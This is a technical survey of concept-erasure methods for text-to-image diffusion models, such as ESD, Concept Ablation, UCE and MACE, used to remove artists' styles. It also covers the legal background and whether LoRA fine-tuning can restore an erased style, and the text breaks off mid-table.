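# Concept erasure in diffusion models and whether erased styles can be relearned with LoRA

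## Image models, artistic styles and low-rank adaptation

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures from written descriptions. It learns from a very large collection of captioned images, most of them scraped from the web, and this teaches it to imitate particular painters and illustrators. For example, a prompt for a harbour "in the style of Van Gogh" produces thick, swirling brushwork. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing, which can be an object or a celebrity's face but in this report is mostly an artist's style. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to teach a trained model something from a few images with little compute. Anyone who has the model can run LoRA on it, so other people may be able to restore a style that was erased.

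The base model is the model before erasure, and the erased model is the same model afterwards. The target style is the style that erasure is meant to remove.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Researchers usually test erasure on Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design behind it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides that design into an autoencoder, a noise-predicting network called the U-Net, and a text encoder.

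The autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. The diffusion model works only on latents, which saves a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the training time for the strongest models that worked directly on pixels at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor (GPU).

Training goes like this. Take an image and its caption, compress the image to a latent $z$, pick a random step $t$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it the later the step. The U-Net sees the noisy latent $z_t$, the step and the encoded caption $c$, and has to guess the noise. The loss is the squared gap between the true noise and the guess, averaged over images, noise and steps:

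$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This loss has no term for artists. The network learns a style because an artist's name in the caption helps it predict the noise in that artist's pictures. The style exists only as the difference the name makes to the predictions, so there is no Van Gogh entry for an engineer to look up and delete. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture.

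The caption gets into the U-Net through cross-attention layers. The text encoder (in Stable Diffusion, typically the text half of CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs) turns the prompt into one vector per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each cross-attention layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

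where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the U-Net's current features of the image and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Every position in the image has a query, and every token has a key and a value. The match between query and key decides how much of each token's value flows to that position. Only two matrices in the layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$, ever touch the text.

The cross-attention weights are an obvious place to edit a model to erase a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls them a gateway to the prompt and illustrates this with two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which positions in the image attend to one another, contributed either way. Blocking a concept in cross-attention is therefore different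 from removing the model's ability to draw it.

One more piece of machinery matters. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed dropping the caption at random during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the model makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

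Papers on erasure usually write the same thing with $\alpha = 1 + w$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the prediction for the prompt. Values above 1 exaggerate the change the prompt makes. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the combined value at $\alpha = 7.5$ is 0.95. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The technique makes erasure harder because at every step it multiplies any faint trace of the style left in the erased model. But the bracketed difference also shows how the artist's name changes the prediction, and Gandikota and colleagues reverse it to train a model to avoid the style.

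*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor to Stable Diffusion with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times as large, mainly because of extra attention blocks. The model's weights are public.

### Why remove a style after training

Artists object to image models that imitate their styles. In its July 2024 *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas Report*, the U.S. Copyright Office relays complaints that a short prompt now yields a virtually unlimited supply of work evoking a named artist, and that this damages the artist's market. One anonymous artist reported that on November 29, 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. The Office calls these concerns serious. McKernan's style was among the five that Gandikota and colleagues erased in 2023, and it was still a test case in *A Concept is More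 Than a Word* (2026). In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues say that every creator should have the right to opt out of large models at any time, for any image.

According to the US Copyright Office, US copyright does not protect style "as a separate element of a work". Copyright protects expression, not ideas, and a style usually can't be defined apart from the particular works that show it. An output "in the style of" an artist may still infringe if it copies protectible parts of a specific work, and training on the artist's own works can sometimes support an infringement claim. Trademark law, unfair-competition law and state rights of publicity may also help artists. The Office decided against recommending a new federal right that would cover style but left room to revisit the question.

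The first copyright class action against image-generation companies, which artists filed in January 2023, has no trial date, and the judge set the hearing on class certification and summary judgment for September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Defendants already rely on the distinction between a style and a particular work. In a separate suit over car photographs, three of them argued in October 2026 that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). In another case, a federal judge signalled in November 2026 that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. could probably pursue their claim that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing images (Clough, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*, 2026).

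The legal pressure to erase a style is real but indirect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report from May 2025, gives developers some incentive to add safeguards. The Office thinks that where these prevent infringing outputs, one of the four fair-use factors (how much of the work the defendant used) will weigh less heavily against the developer. The report also says that imitating a style "may impact the creator's market" even when no single work is copied closely, but Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* points out that this view has no basis in controlling case law.

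The most direct way to remove an artist's style is to retrain the model from scratch without the artist's pictures. Gandikota and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered dataset, or about 17 years on a single GPU. That filter was meant to remove explicit images, and it missed some. Filtering out a style is harder, because the model may have learned it from a large and unknown subset of the data. Editing the trained model takes only minutes. Kumari and colleagues' method takes about five minutes per concept, and in *VisualErase* (2026), erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 14 minutes with one method and 30 with another, on a single H100 GPU. At that speed, a developer could plausibly honour removal requests one at a time.

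### Hosted models and open weights

How durable an erasure needs to be depends on who holds the weights. The operator of a hosted model can refuse prompts, filter outputs and decline to let anyone train the model further. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. In Getty Images' British case against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in dispute, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Blocking prompts works only where the company runs the model.

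Publishing a model's weights removes these controls. The first version of Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety filter that users could switch off. This was a large part of the case for erasure in 2023, when Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is right about users who would delete a filter, because erasure leaves no filter to delete. But someone who continues training the weights is much better equipped to get around erasure.

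As a safeguard, concept erasure also depends on the base model staying private. Anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for free, so nobody needs to recover a concept from an erased copy. Researchers use Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a stand-in for a model whose developer would erase concepts before releasing it.

### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, invented the technique for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

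$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the user picks. The correction can change the layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a large model to a new task seldom needs more than a few directions.

Some cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 measure 768 by 320 and have 245,760 weights. At rank 4, $B$ has 768 × 4 = 3,072 weights and $A$ has 4 × 320 = 1,280, for a total of 4,352, under 2% of the original. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. On the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter on the query and value matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Adapters that small are easy to train and share.

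Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If a style is missing at step zero and present at step 500, training caused it to appear. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ and save the result as an ordinary matrix, with no slowdown and no separate adapter to load.

Many erasure methods shift the key and value matrices of cross-attention, often by a modest amount, so a LoRA adapter on the same matrices may only have to shift them back to undo the erasure. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and how quickly.

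LoRA is often combined with one of two personalisation techniques. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li et al., 2022) fine-tunes the model on three to five images of a subject so that a rare identifier in the prompt refers to it. Training takes about five minutes on one A100 GPU. Textual inversion, from *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf et al., 2022), leaves the model frozen and learns only a new word vector to represent an object or style shown in three to five images.

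### What a good erasure must achieve

Erasure must at least remove the target. Kim and Qi's formal definition requires that, given a prompt containing the erased concept, the model's output not belong to the set of images typical of that concept. To determine what appears instead, Kumari and colleagues have the user name an anchor concept, a harmless and usually broader category such as "painting", and train the model to treat the target as the anchor. The prompt "Olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" should then give a normal painting of olive trees.

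Users may misspell an artist's name or leave it out, so erasure also has to work on prompts that lack the exact name. Kumari and colleagues tested the misspelling "Van Gough". The prompt still produced the style when they had changed only the text embedding, but not when they had changed the cross-attention weights. A misspelling is a mild test, since a user could also name a famous painting or describe the brushwork.

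Erasing one artist's style should leave other styles intact. *A Concept is More Than a Word* uses 1,000 images to test whether McKernan's style is gone and 960 prompts to check 24 other artists, including Thomas Kinkade and Kilian Eng. Preserving other styles can conflict with removing the target style thoroughly. Gandikota and colleagues found that changing layers outside cross-attention stripped aspects of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' pictures. Changing only cross-attention minimized this damage, but it removed the style specifically when the prompt named Van Gogh. An erasure broad enough to cover every paraphrase will probably also damage some similar styles.

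Last, the erasure has to hold when someone trains the model further. Kim and Qi's formal statement does not cover this, because it describes the model as released. A model can meet the other three requirements and still produce the style again after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

An erased style can return in two ways. Relearning is the return of the style after someone deliberately trains the model on images of it, for example by training a LoRA on ten Van Gogh paintings. Revival is the return of the style after further training on images that do not show it. For example, a user who doesn't know that Van Gogh's style was erased can train the model on photographs of a dog and find that prompts for Van Gogh work again.

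Revival is also stronger evidence than relearning that the erased style was still in the weights. In relearning, the training images show the style, so even a model that had never seen a Van Gogh would pick up some of it, and success alone does not prove that the erasure left anything behind. In revival, the dog photographs cannot have supplied the brushwork, so it must already have been in the weights.

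## Erasing a style by retraining the model against it

The most direct way to erase a style from a trained model is to keep training it with a new goal. Kim and Qi reduce most of these methods to one formula: adjust the weights to minimize the squared difference between the noise the model predicts for a prompt naming the style and some other chosen prediction. The methods differ mainly in which prediction they train the model to match and which weights they adjust.

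### Training away from the style

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the style's name, not example paintings. This is because the base model's predictions already change when a prompt includes "Van Gogh", and ESD retrains the model to shift them in the opposite direction.

The method starts from a wish about probabilities. An image should become less likely the more strongly the base model associates it with the style:

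$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights of the base model, $\theta$ are the weights of the copy under training, $c$ is the concept to erase, and $\eta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole image, but a diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds, up to scale, to the gradient of a log-probability. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule to $P(c \mid x)$ and differentiating turns the ratio into simple arithmetic on noise predictions. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline, gives the resulting loss as

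$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big]\Big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the copy's prediction for the artist's name, which training changes. The large brackets contain the target, which is the frozen model's prediction without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the difference the name makes to that model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance strengthens a prompt by adding a multiple of this difference instead of subtracting it. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified the difference and decoded it into an image, they could see the patterns of the style.

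In the guidance example above, the base model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With $\eta = 1$, ESD trains the prediction with the prompt toward 0.1, so the style's name would lower the prediction instead of raising it. If training reaches this target and leaves the promptless prediction at 0.2, guidance at generation time with $\alpha = 7.5$ gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.1 - 0.2) = -0.55$, compared with 0.95 for the base model. So where ESD has worked, guidance strengthens the push away from the style.

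In each training step, the copy partly denoises a picture with the artist's name as the prompt. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without. These two predictions determine the training target, and one gradient update moves the copy's prediction towards it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, one picture at a time, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

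The loss has no term that protects other styles, so protecting them depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u trains only the others. Because changes outside cross-attention also alter other painters' styles, Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u only for content that should not appear under any prompt. The drawback of ESD-x is that it leaves the layers that render the brushwork unchanged.

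ESD-x has some effect beyond the exact words it is trained to erase. In a test with an object, Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompted for the Eiffel Tower by name. The base model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average, about half as often. Erasing the name and prompting with paraphrases gave similar results.

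### How well ESD removed five styles in 2023

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on the styles of Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series "Ajin: Demi-Human", all of which Stable Diffusion reportedly imitates. They recruited 13 participants, who gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, participants saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The sixth image could be another real work by that artist, a work by a similar human artist, or a generated picture. For comparison, the study included Safe Latent Diffusion and a negative prompt containing the artist's name, which both steer the model during generation without changing its weights.

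| Source of the image | Rating, artist's own style | Rating after erasing a different artist |
|---|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 (± 0.15) | |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 (± 0.18) | |
| Stable Diffusion, nothing erased | 3.21 (± 0.15) | |
| ESD-x | 1.12 (± 0.06) | 2.92 (± 0.18) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 (± 0.14) | 2.50 (± 0.16) |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 (± 0.16) | 2.44 (± 0.15) |

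ESD-x scored near the bottom of the scale. Its pictures looked less like McKernan's or Kinkade's work than paintings by similar human artists did. This is consistent with its training goal, which steers the model away from the style rather than only toward a neutral alternative. It did little damage to other artists' styles, which scored 2.92, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

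This is good evidence for a narrow claim. Every prompt named the artist, which is the case ESD-x is built for, and the rating does not show whether the new pictures are still good paintings. The same paper also reports LPIPS, a perceptual distance between each picture and the one the base model draws for the same prompt. Across ten erased styles, including Van Gogh, Picasso and Rembrandt, the distance averaged 0.38 for the target style and 0.21 for other styles. So pictures that ESD-x was meant to leave alone changed more than half as much as those it was meant to change. Gandikota and colleagues call this interference minimal. LPIPS also counts harmless changes, such as a tree in a different place, so the interference is probably more than minimal but less than these figures suggest.

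### Training toward an anchor

ESD does not control what replaces the erased style. *All but One* (2023) criticises it for tending to map the target to something unrelated and for disturbing the layout of images that don't involve the target. Kumari and colleagues' Concept Ablation specifies the replacement by training the model to treat the target as a chosen anchor concept.

For a style, the anchor is painting in general. Kumari and colleagues first retrieved 200 prompts close in meaning to "painting" and had the base model generate 1,000 images from them. They then made a target version of each prompt by adding "in the style of Van Gogh" or a variation. This gives triples of an ordinary painting, its prompt $c_a$ and the same prompt with the artist added, $c$. The loss, after adding noise to the painting, is

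$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_a)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\big\rVert\,\right]$$

where $w_t$ weights the different noise levels and "sg" (stop-gradient) tells the training procedure to treat the anchor's prediction as fixed, so that only the prediction for the artist moves. In theory the anchor's prediction should come from a frozen copy, as in ESD. Kumari and colleagues save memory by taking it from the model under training, on the assumption that its handling of ordinary paintings hardly changes in such a short run. They can also add the standard training loss on the anchor pictures, to hold that behaviour in place.

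*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also tests two alternatives to its main method. One pairs the prompt "olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" with an ordinary painting of olive trees and trains in the usual way. This works, but it converges more slowly than the main method and preserves related concepts no better. The other maximises the training loss on pictures of the target, and the model gradually produces noise and loses neighbouring concepts too. Pushing a model away from a concept is destructive without a defined end point. ESD avoids this only because it trains towards a fixed target computed from the frozen model's predictions.

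Kumari and colleagues (2023) erased the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski. For each erased artist, they also tested the other three and a fifth painter, Jeremy Mann, generating 200 images per concept from ten prompts. Their main measure was the CLIP score, which is CLIP's estimate of how similar an image is to a text such as "Van Gogh style". The target style faded early in training, while the other artists' styles stayed largely intact. They could also erase all four styles from a single model by training it proportionally longer. General image quality barely suffered, with the average FID on everyday captions (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) rising from 16.35 before erasure to 16.99 after. They treated ESD as concurrent work and did not compare their method with it on styles.

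After Van Gogh's style was erased, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*, because nothing in the training prompts tied that title to the artist. When Gandikota and colleagues erased only *The Starry Night*, Van Gogh's general style remained. Removing an artist therefore calls for listing the famous works and erasing them as well. Erasing Van Gogh also sometimes slightly degraded the model's Monet images.

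A variant of the loss may reduce the first problem. It trains on noisy pictures in the target style instead of ordinary paintings, so training covers the pictures the model would otherwise have drawn for that artist. The variant did slightly better on styles and removed famous paintings without extra steps, but it did worse on objects, and Kumari and colleagues kept the standard version as their default. For someone who only has to erase styles, the variant still looks like the better choice.

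Kumari and colleagues are also more open about durability than Gandikota and colleagues. They write that their method does not stop a user who has the weights from putting the concept back.

### Choosing the weights and balancing two losses

ESD and Concept Ablation choose whole groups of layers in advance. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, let the target pick the weights. They compute the ordinary training loss on images of the target and look at its gradient. A weight with a large gradient matters a lot for drawing the target, and one with a small gradient matters little. They set the threshold at the median, which leaves half the weights frozen and the other half free:

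$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\lvert \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)\rvert \ge \gamma\big)$$

$D_f$ is the set of images to forget and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Training then adjusts the free weights to minimise a loss with two parts. One part pulls the prediction for the target concept towards the prediction for a different concept, and the other is the standard training loss on the images to keep. When Fan and colleagues instead picked the same share of weights at random, in a small model trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object), the model sometimes produced noise for the erased class and drew other classes badly.

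The two parts of such a loss can pull in opposite directions. Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, watched this happen with a simple weighted sum on the same kind of small model: updates that helped retention tended to hurt forgetting, and the reverse, in alternation. Their method, EraseDiff, gives retention priority and adds only as much forgetting as each step needs. It first trains a temporary copy for a few steps on forgetting alone, to see how low the forgetting loss could go. The gap between that level and the current one is $g$. The update direction is then

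$$\delta = \nabla L_r + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \kappa - \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla L_r}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2}\right\}$$

where $L_r$ is the loss on the images to keep and $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. Suppose the model had only two weights, with $\nabla g = (1, 0)$, $\nabla L_r = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. A step for retention alone would make forgetting worse, because the first numbers have opposite signs. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\delta = (0.1, 1)$, which reduces both losses. If the retention step had already reduced $g$ by enough, $\lambda$ would be zero.

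The evidence for both methods comes mainly from objects. Wu and colleagues compare ESD, SalUn and EraseDiff on ten classes from Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet. On average, a classifier no longer recognises the erased class 99.40% of the time with ESD, 99.82% with SalUn and 99.91% with EraseDiff. The FID on the remaining classes is 1.49, 1.22 and 1.11, respectively. These differences are small, and the ranking changes from class to class.

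Baseline results also vary widely between papers. For the same ten classes, Gandikota and colleagues found that a classifier still recognised the erased class in 12.6% of ESD-u's images on average, and in 54.2% for churches. Fan and colleagues' figure for churches under ESD was 1.4%. Different settings probably explain the gap, which is much larger than any of the differences between the methods. A good score on objects is also weak evidence that a method erases styles well, because a style is spread over the whole picture, while a church has parts that a classifier can find or miss (ESD sometimes removed only the crosses).

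SalUn and EraseDiff both need example images of what the model should forget and what it should keep. The base model can generate these images, so the requirement is a minor inconvenience.

### Settings that decide the outcome

Kumari and colleagues compared different anchors only for Grumpy Cat, where both a specific breed (British Shorthair) and the whole cat family worked. For styles, they always used generic painting as the anchor. An anchor much closer to the target, such as "Impressionist painting" for Monet, would presumably leave much of the style in place, since the model would have little to unlearn. *All but One* also criticizes Concept Ablation for affecting concepts close to the target.

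For both ESD and Concept Ablation, retraining the cross-attention weights is the safer way to erase a named style. Changing only the text embedding of the artist's name preserves neighbouring concepts slightly better, but it is too easy to get around, as with the misspelling "Van Gough".

Gandikota and colleagues set the guidance strength $\eta$ to 1 for their main style experiments and varied it only for explicit content. There, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased removal from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%. If styles behave similarly, raising $\eta$ very far to remove a stubborn style is not worth the damage to unrelated concepts.

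**Training length and data.** Concept Ablation needs about 100 steps for one concept, and ESD used 1,000 much smaller steps. Stopping early leaves some of the style in the model, but damage to other concepts builds up over long runs, so it makes sense to save checkpoints and test each one on the target and related concepts. In tests on Grumpy Cat, 200 training images did slightly worse than 1,000 on related concepts, and 10,000 did no better than 1,000. Cutting the number of distinct prompts from 200 to 50 or 10 slowed convergence.

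Wu and colleagues also found in EraseDiff that larger steps and more rounds of forgetting erased more thoroughly but lowered the quality of everything else.

### New models and wider prompts, 2025–26

The ESD loss has been adapted to newer image generators such as Flux. These replace Stable Diffusion's U-Net with a transformer, and they predict a velocity (the direction from noise to image) rather than the noise itself. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything applies the same negative guidance to these velocity predictions. It also penalizes the model's attention to the target's words, and alternates between erasing the target and preserving unrelated concepts. It stores the changes as a LoRA, the same technique that can be used to relearn an erased style.

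Other recent work criticizes ESD's reliance on a single name. *CRCE* (2025) faults ESD for treating the target in isolation, without distinguishing related concepts from unrelated ones. *A Concept is More Than a Word* proposes Diversified Unlearning, an add-on that replaces the bare name with many short prompts containing the target. For McKernan, these keep the style fixed and vary the subject, as in "a work of art of a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan". A language model suggests the prompts, and the researchers keep only those that reliably produce the target. Each prompt has a matching version with an anchor in place of the target, so the training compares two nearly identical scenes. Concept Ablation already worked much like this in 2023, with 200 paired prompts. Diversified Unlearning's contribution is to add the idea to ESD and four other methods and measure the gain.

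The paper reports better erasure and better retention across five settings, one of which is artistic style, but its main text gives figures only for celebrities, the character Mario and explicit content. When ten celebrities were erased at once, a vision-language model scored the resemblance to them out of 100. Diversifying ESD lowered that score from 11.78 to 5.50. For 15 celebrities meant to be kept, it raised the score from 31.68 to 46.15, a large improvement that still leaves many faces unrecognisable. On Mario, ESD improved modestly, from 16.25 to 13.50, and one of the other methods, a closed-form edit, got worse at erasing him. An artist's style is a single concept, as Mario is, so the Mario result may be the better guide to what a developer would gain.

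The researchers also varied the prompts when erasing the actor Henry Cavill. Results improved as the prompts became more detailed, up to the third of four levels. The most detailed prompts, which added a bridge at dawn and a second person, did worse, apparently because the extra content outweighed the face. Varying the number of prompts from 5 to 50 made little difference. For a style, this would mean using around 20 short prompts with varied subjects, each checked on the base model first.

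## Erasing a style by editing weights or adding a module

ESD and Concept Ablation retrain the model in small steps. If an erasure changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that are applied to the prompt's embeddings, a formula can give the new matrices directly. Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and attach a small trained module that suppresses the style.

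### Computing the new weights with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, proposed the best-known formula of this kind, called UCE. (The lead author also led the work on ESD, but the team was different.) The user supplies the names of the artists to erase, an anchor such as "art", and a list of artists to preserve. Call the set of text-encoder vectors, or embeddings, for the names to erase $E$ and the set for the names to preserve $P$. For an erased embedding $c_i$, the desired output is whatever the old matrix gives for the anchor, $v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_*$. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

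$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The "erase" sum is small when the artist's name produces the anchor's output. The "preserve" sum is small when every artist on the list still produces the old output. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one line. Put all the embeddings, erased and preserved, side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and put the output that each one should produce in the matching column of a matrix $V$. Then

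$$W = V C^T \big(C C^T\big)^{-1}$$

The product $V C^T$ pairs each embedding with the output it should have, and the inverse corrects for overlap between embeddings. UCE applies the formula to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers, which takes less than a minute. If a name has several tokens, the edit uses the last one.

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction of the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term for each coordinate axis. With these terms and no preserved artists, the formula becomes the one used by TIME, an older method that discourages change equally in all directions.

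### What happens when two styles overlap

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the matrix has one row, so each name produces a single output. Van Gogh's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and Monet's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The old matrix is $(1, 0.5)$, so both names produce an output of 1. The anchor produces 0, and each coordinate axis has a preservation weight of 0.1. A third painter, at $(0, 1)$, is on neither list.

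| Name | Old output | After erasing Van Gogh, Monet not on the preserve list | After erasing Van Gogh, Monet on the preserve list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Monet (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Third painter (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

If Monet isn't on the preserve list, erasing Van Gogh cuts Monet's output by more than half, because the two embeddings share their first coordinate. Listing Monet recovers most of this loss but slightly weakens Van Gogh's erasure. The new matrix, $(0.13, 1.06)$, makes up for Monet's loss by raising the second number, which also more than doubles the third painter's output. A short preserve list can therefore shift the damage to artists who aren't on it.

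The same algebra shows how small the edit is. Write $A$ for the matrix that the formula inverts. Then

$$W - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_{c_i \in E} \big(v_i^* - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i\big)\, c_i^T A^{-1}$$

Each erased embedding contributes one column times one row, so erasing a single artist adds a rank-1 correction to each matrix. A rank-4 LoRA adapter on the same matrices could reverse this edit exactly.

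### How many styles UCE can remove

Gandikota and colleagues erased some of a set of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preserve list. Erasing 100 artists barely affected images generated from everyday captions, with the CLIP score falling from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID rising from 14.49 to 15.09. Erasing 500 badly damaged the model, with a CLIP score of 21.06 and an FID of 72.40. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to make images.

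The preserve list should be long, since adding names takes little effort. Another test erased the styles of 10 artists and checked 100 others who were on neither list. The edit left those others almost unchanged only when the preserve list had at least 500 names.

Independent results for UCE are less favourable. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) compared erasure methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles in which a classifier judges the images. After UCE, the erased style was missing from 98.4% of the images prompted to show it, but the classifier recognised the other styles only 60.2% of the time. ESD removed the target style equally well, and the classifier still recognised the other styles 81.0% of the time.

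Later work tries to improve the formula. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form update several times to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. Kim and Qi describe EMCID, which combines a round of self-distillation with closed-form updates and handles more than 1,000 edits at once.

### MACE: a formula plus one LoRA per artist

UCE edits the embedding of the artist's name, but the text encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" the vector for "harbour" also contains some information about Van Gogh. Lu, Wang and colleagues show this effect in *MACE*. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

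MACE (mass concept erasure) starts with the words around the target phrase. A closed-form update, much like UCE's, gives each of these words the key and value it would have if the prompt named a generic concept instead. The target phrase keeps its original keys and values at this stage. Preservation terms, estimated by default from a large set of everyday captions, limit changes to the rest of the model.

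Then MACE trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept, on the same two matrices. The base model generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation tool marks where the target appears in them. Over 50 training steps, the adapter learns to reduce the attention between those regions and the target's words. Training concentrates on the later part of image generation, when the details form. Early on, a portrait of Bill Clinton could still become a portrait of any man named Bill, so changing the early generation steps would also harm images of Bill Murray. The mask probably helps less for a style, because a style fills the picture.

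The last stage merges the adapters into the model. Simply averaging them weakens each one and creates interference, so MACE solves another least-squares problem:

$$\min_{W^*}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \big\lVert W^* e_j - (W' + \Delta W_i)\, e_j \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{p} \big\lVert W^* e_p - W_{\text{old}}\, e_p \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $W'$ is the matrix after the first stage, $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for concept $i$, $e_j$ are embeddings from prompts naming that concept, and $e_p$ are embeddings to preserve. The merged matrix should respond to each artist's name as that artist's own adapter would. In a test with 100 erased celebrities, a face detector recognised the celebrities meant to be kept in 32% of images after plain averaging and in 62% after this merge. Adding the emphasis on later steps raised the second figure to 85%.

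Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artistic styles at once and checked 100 others. These are CLIP scores for prompts naming the artists, plus FID on everyday captions:

| Method | Erased styles (lower is better) | Retained styles (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
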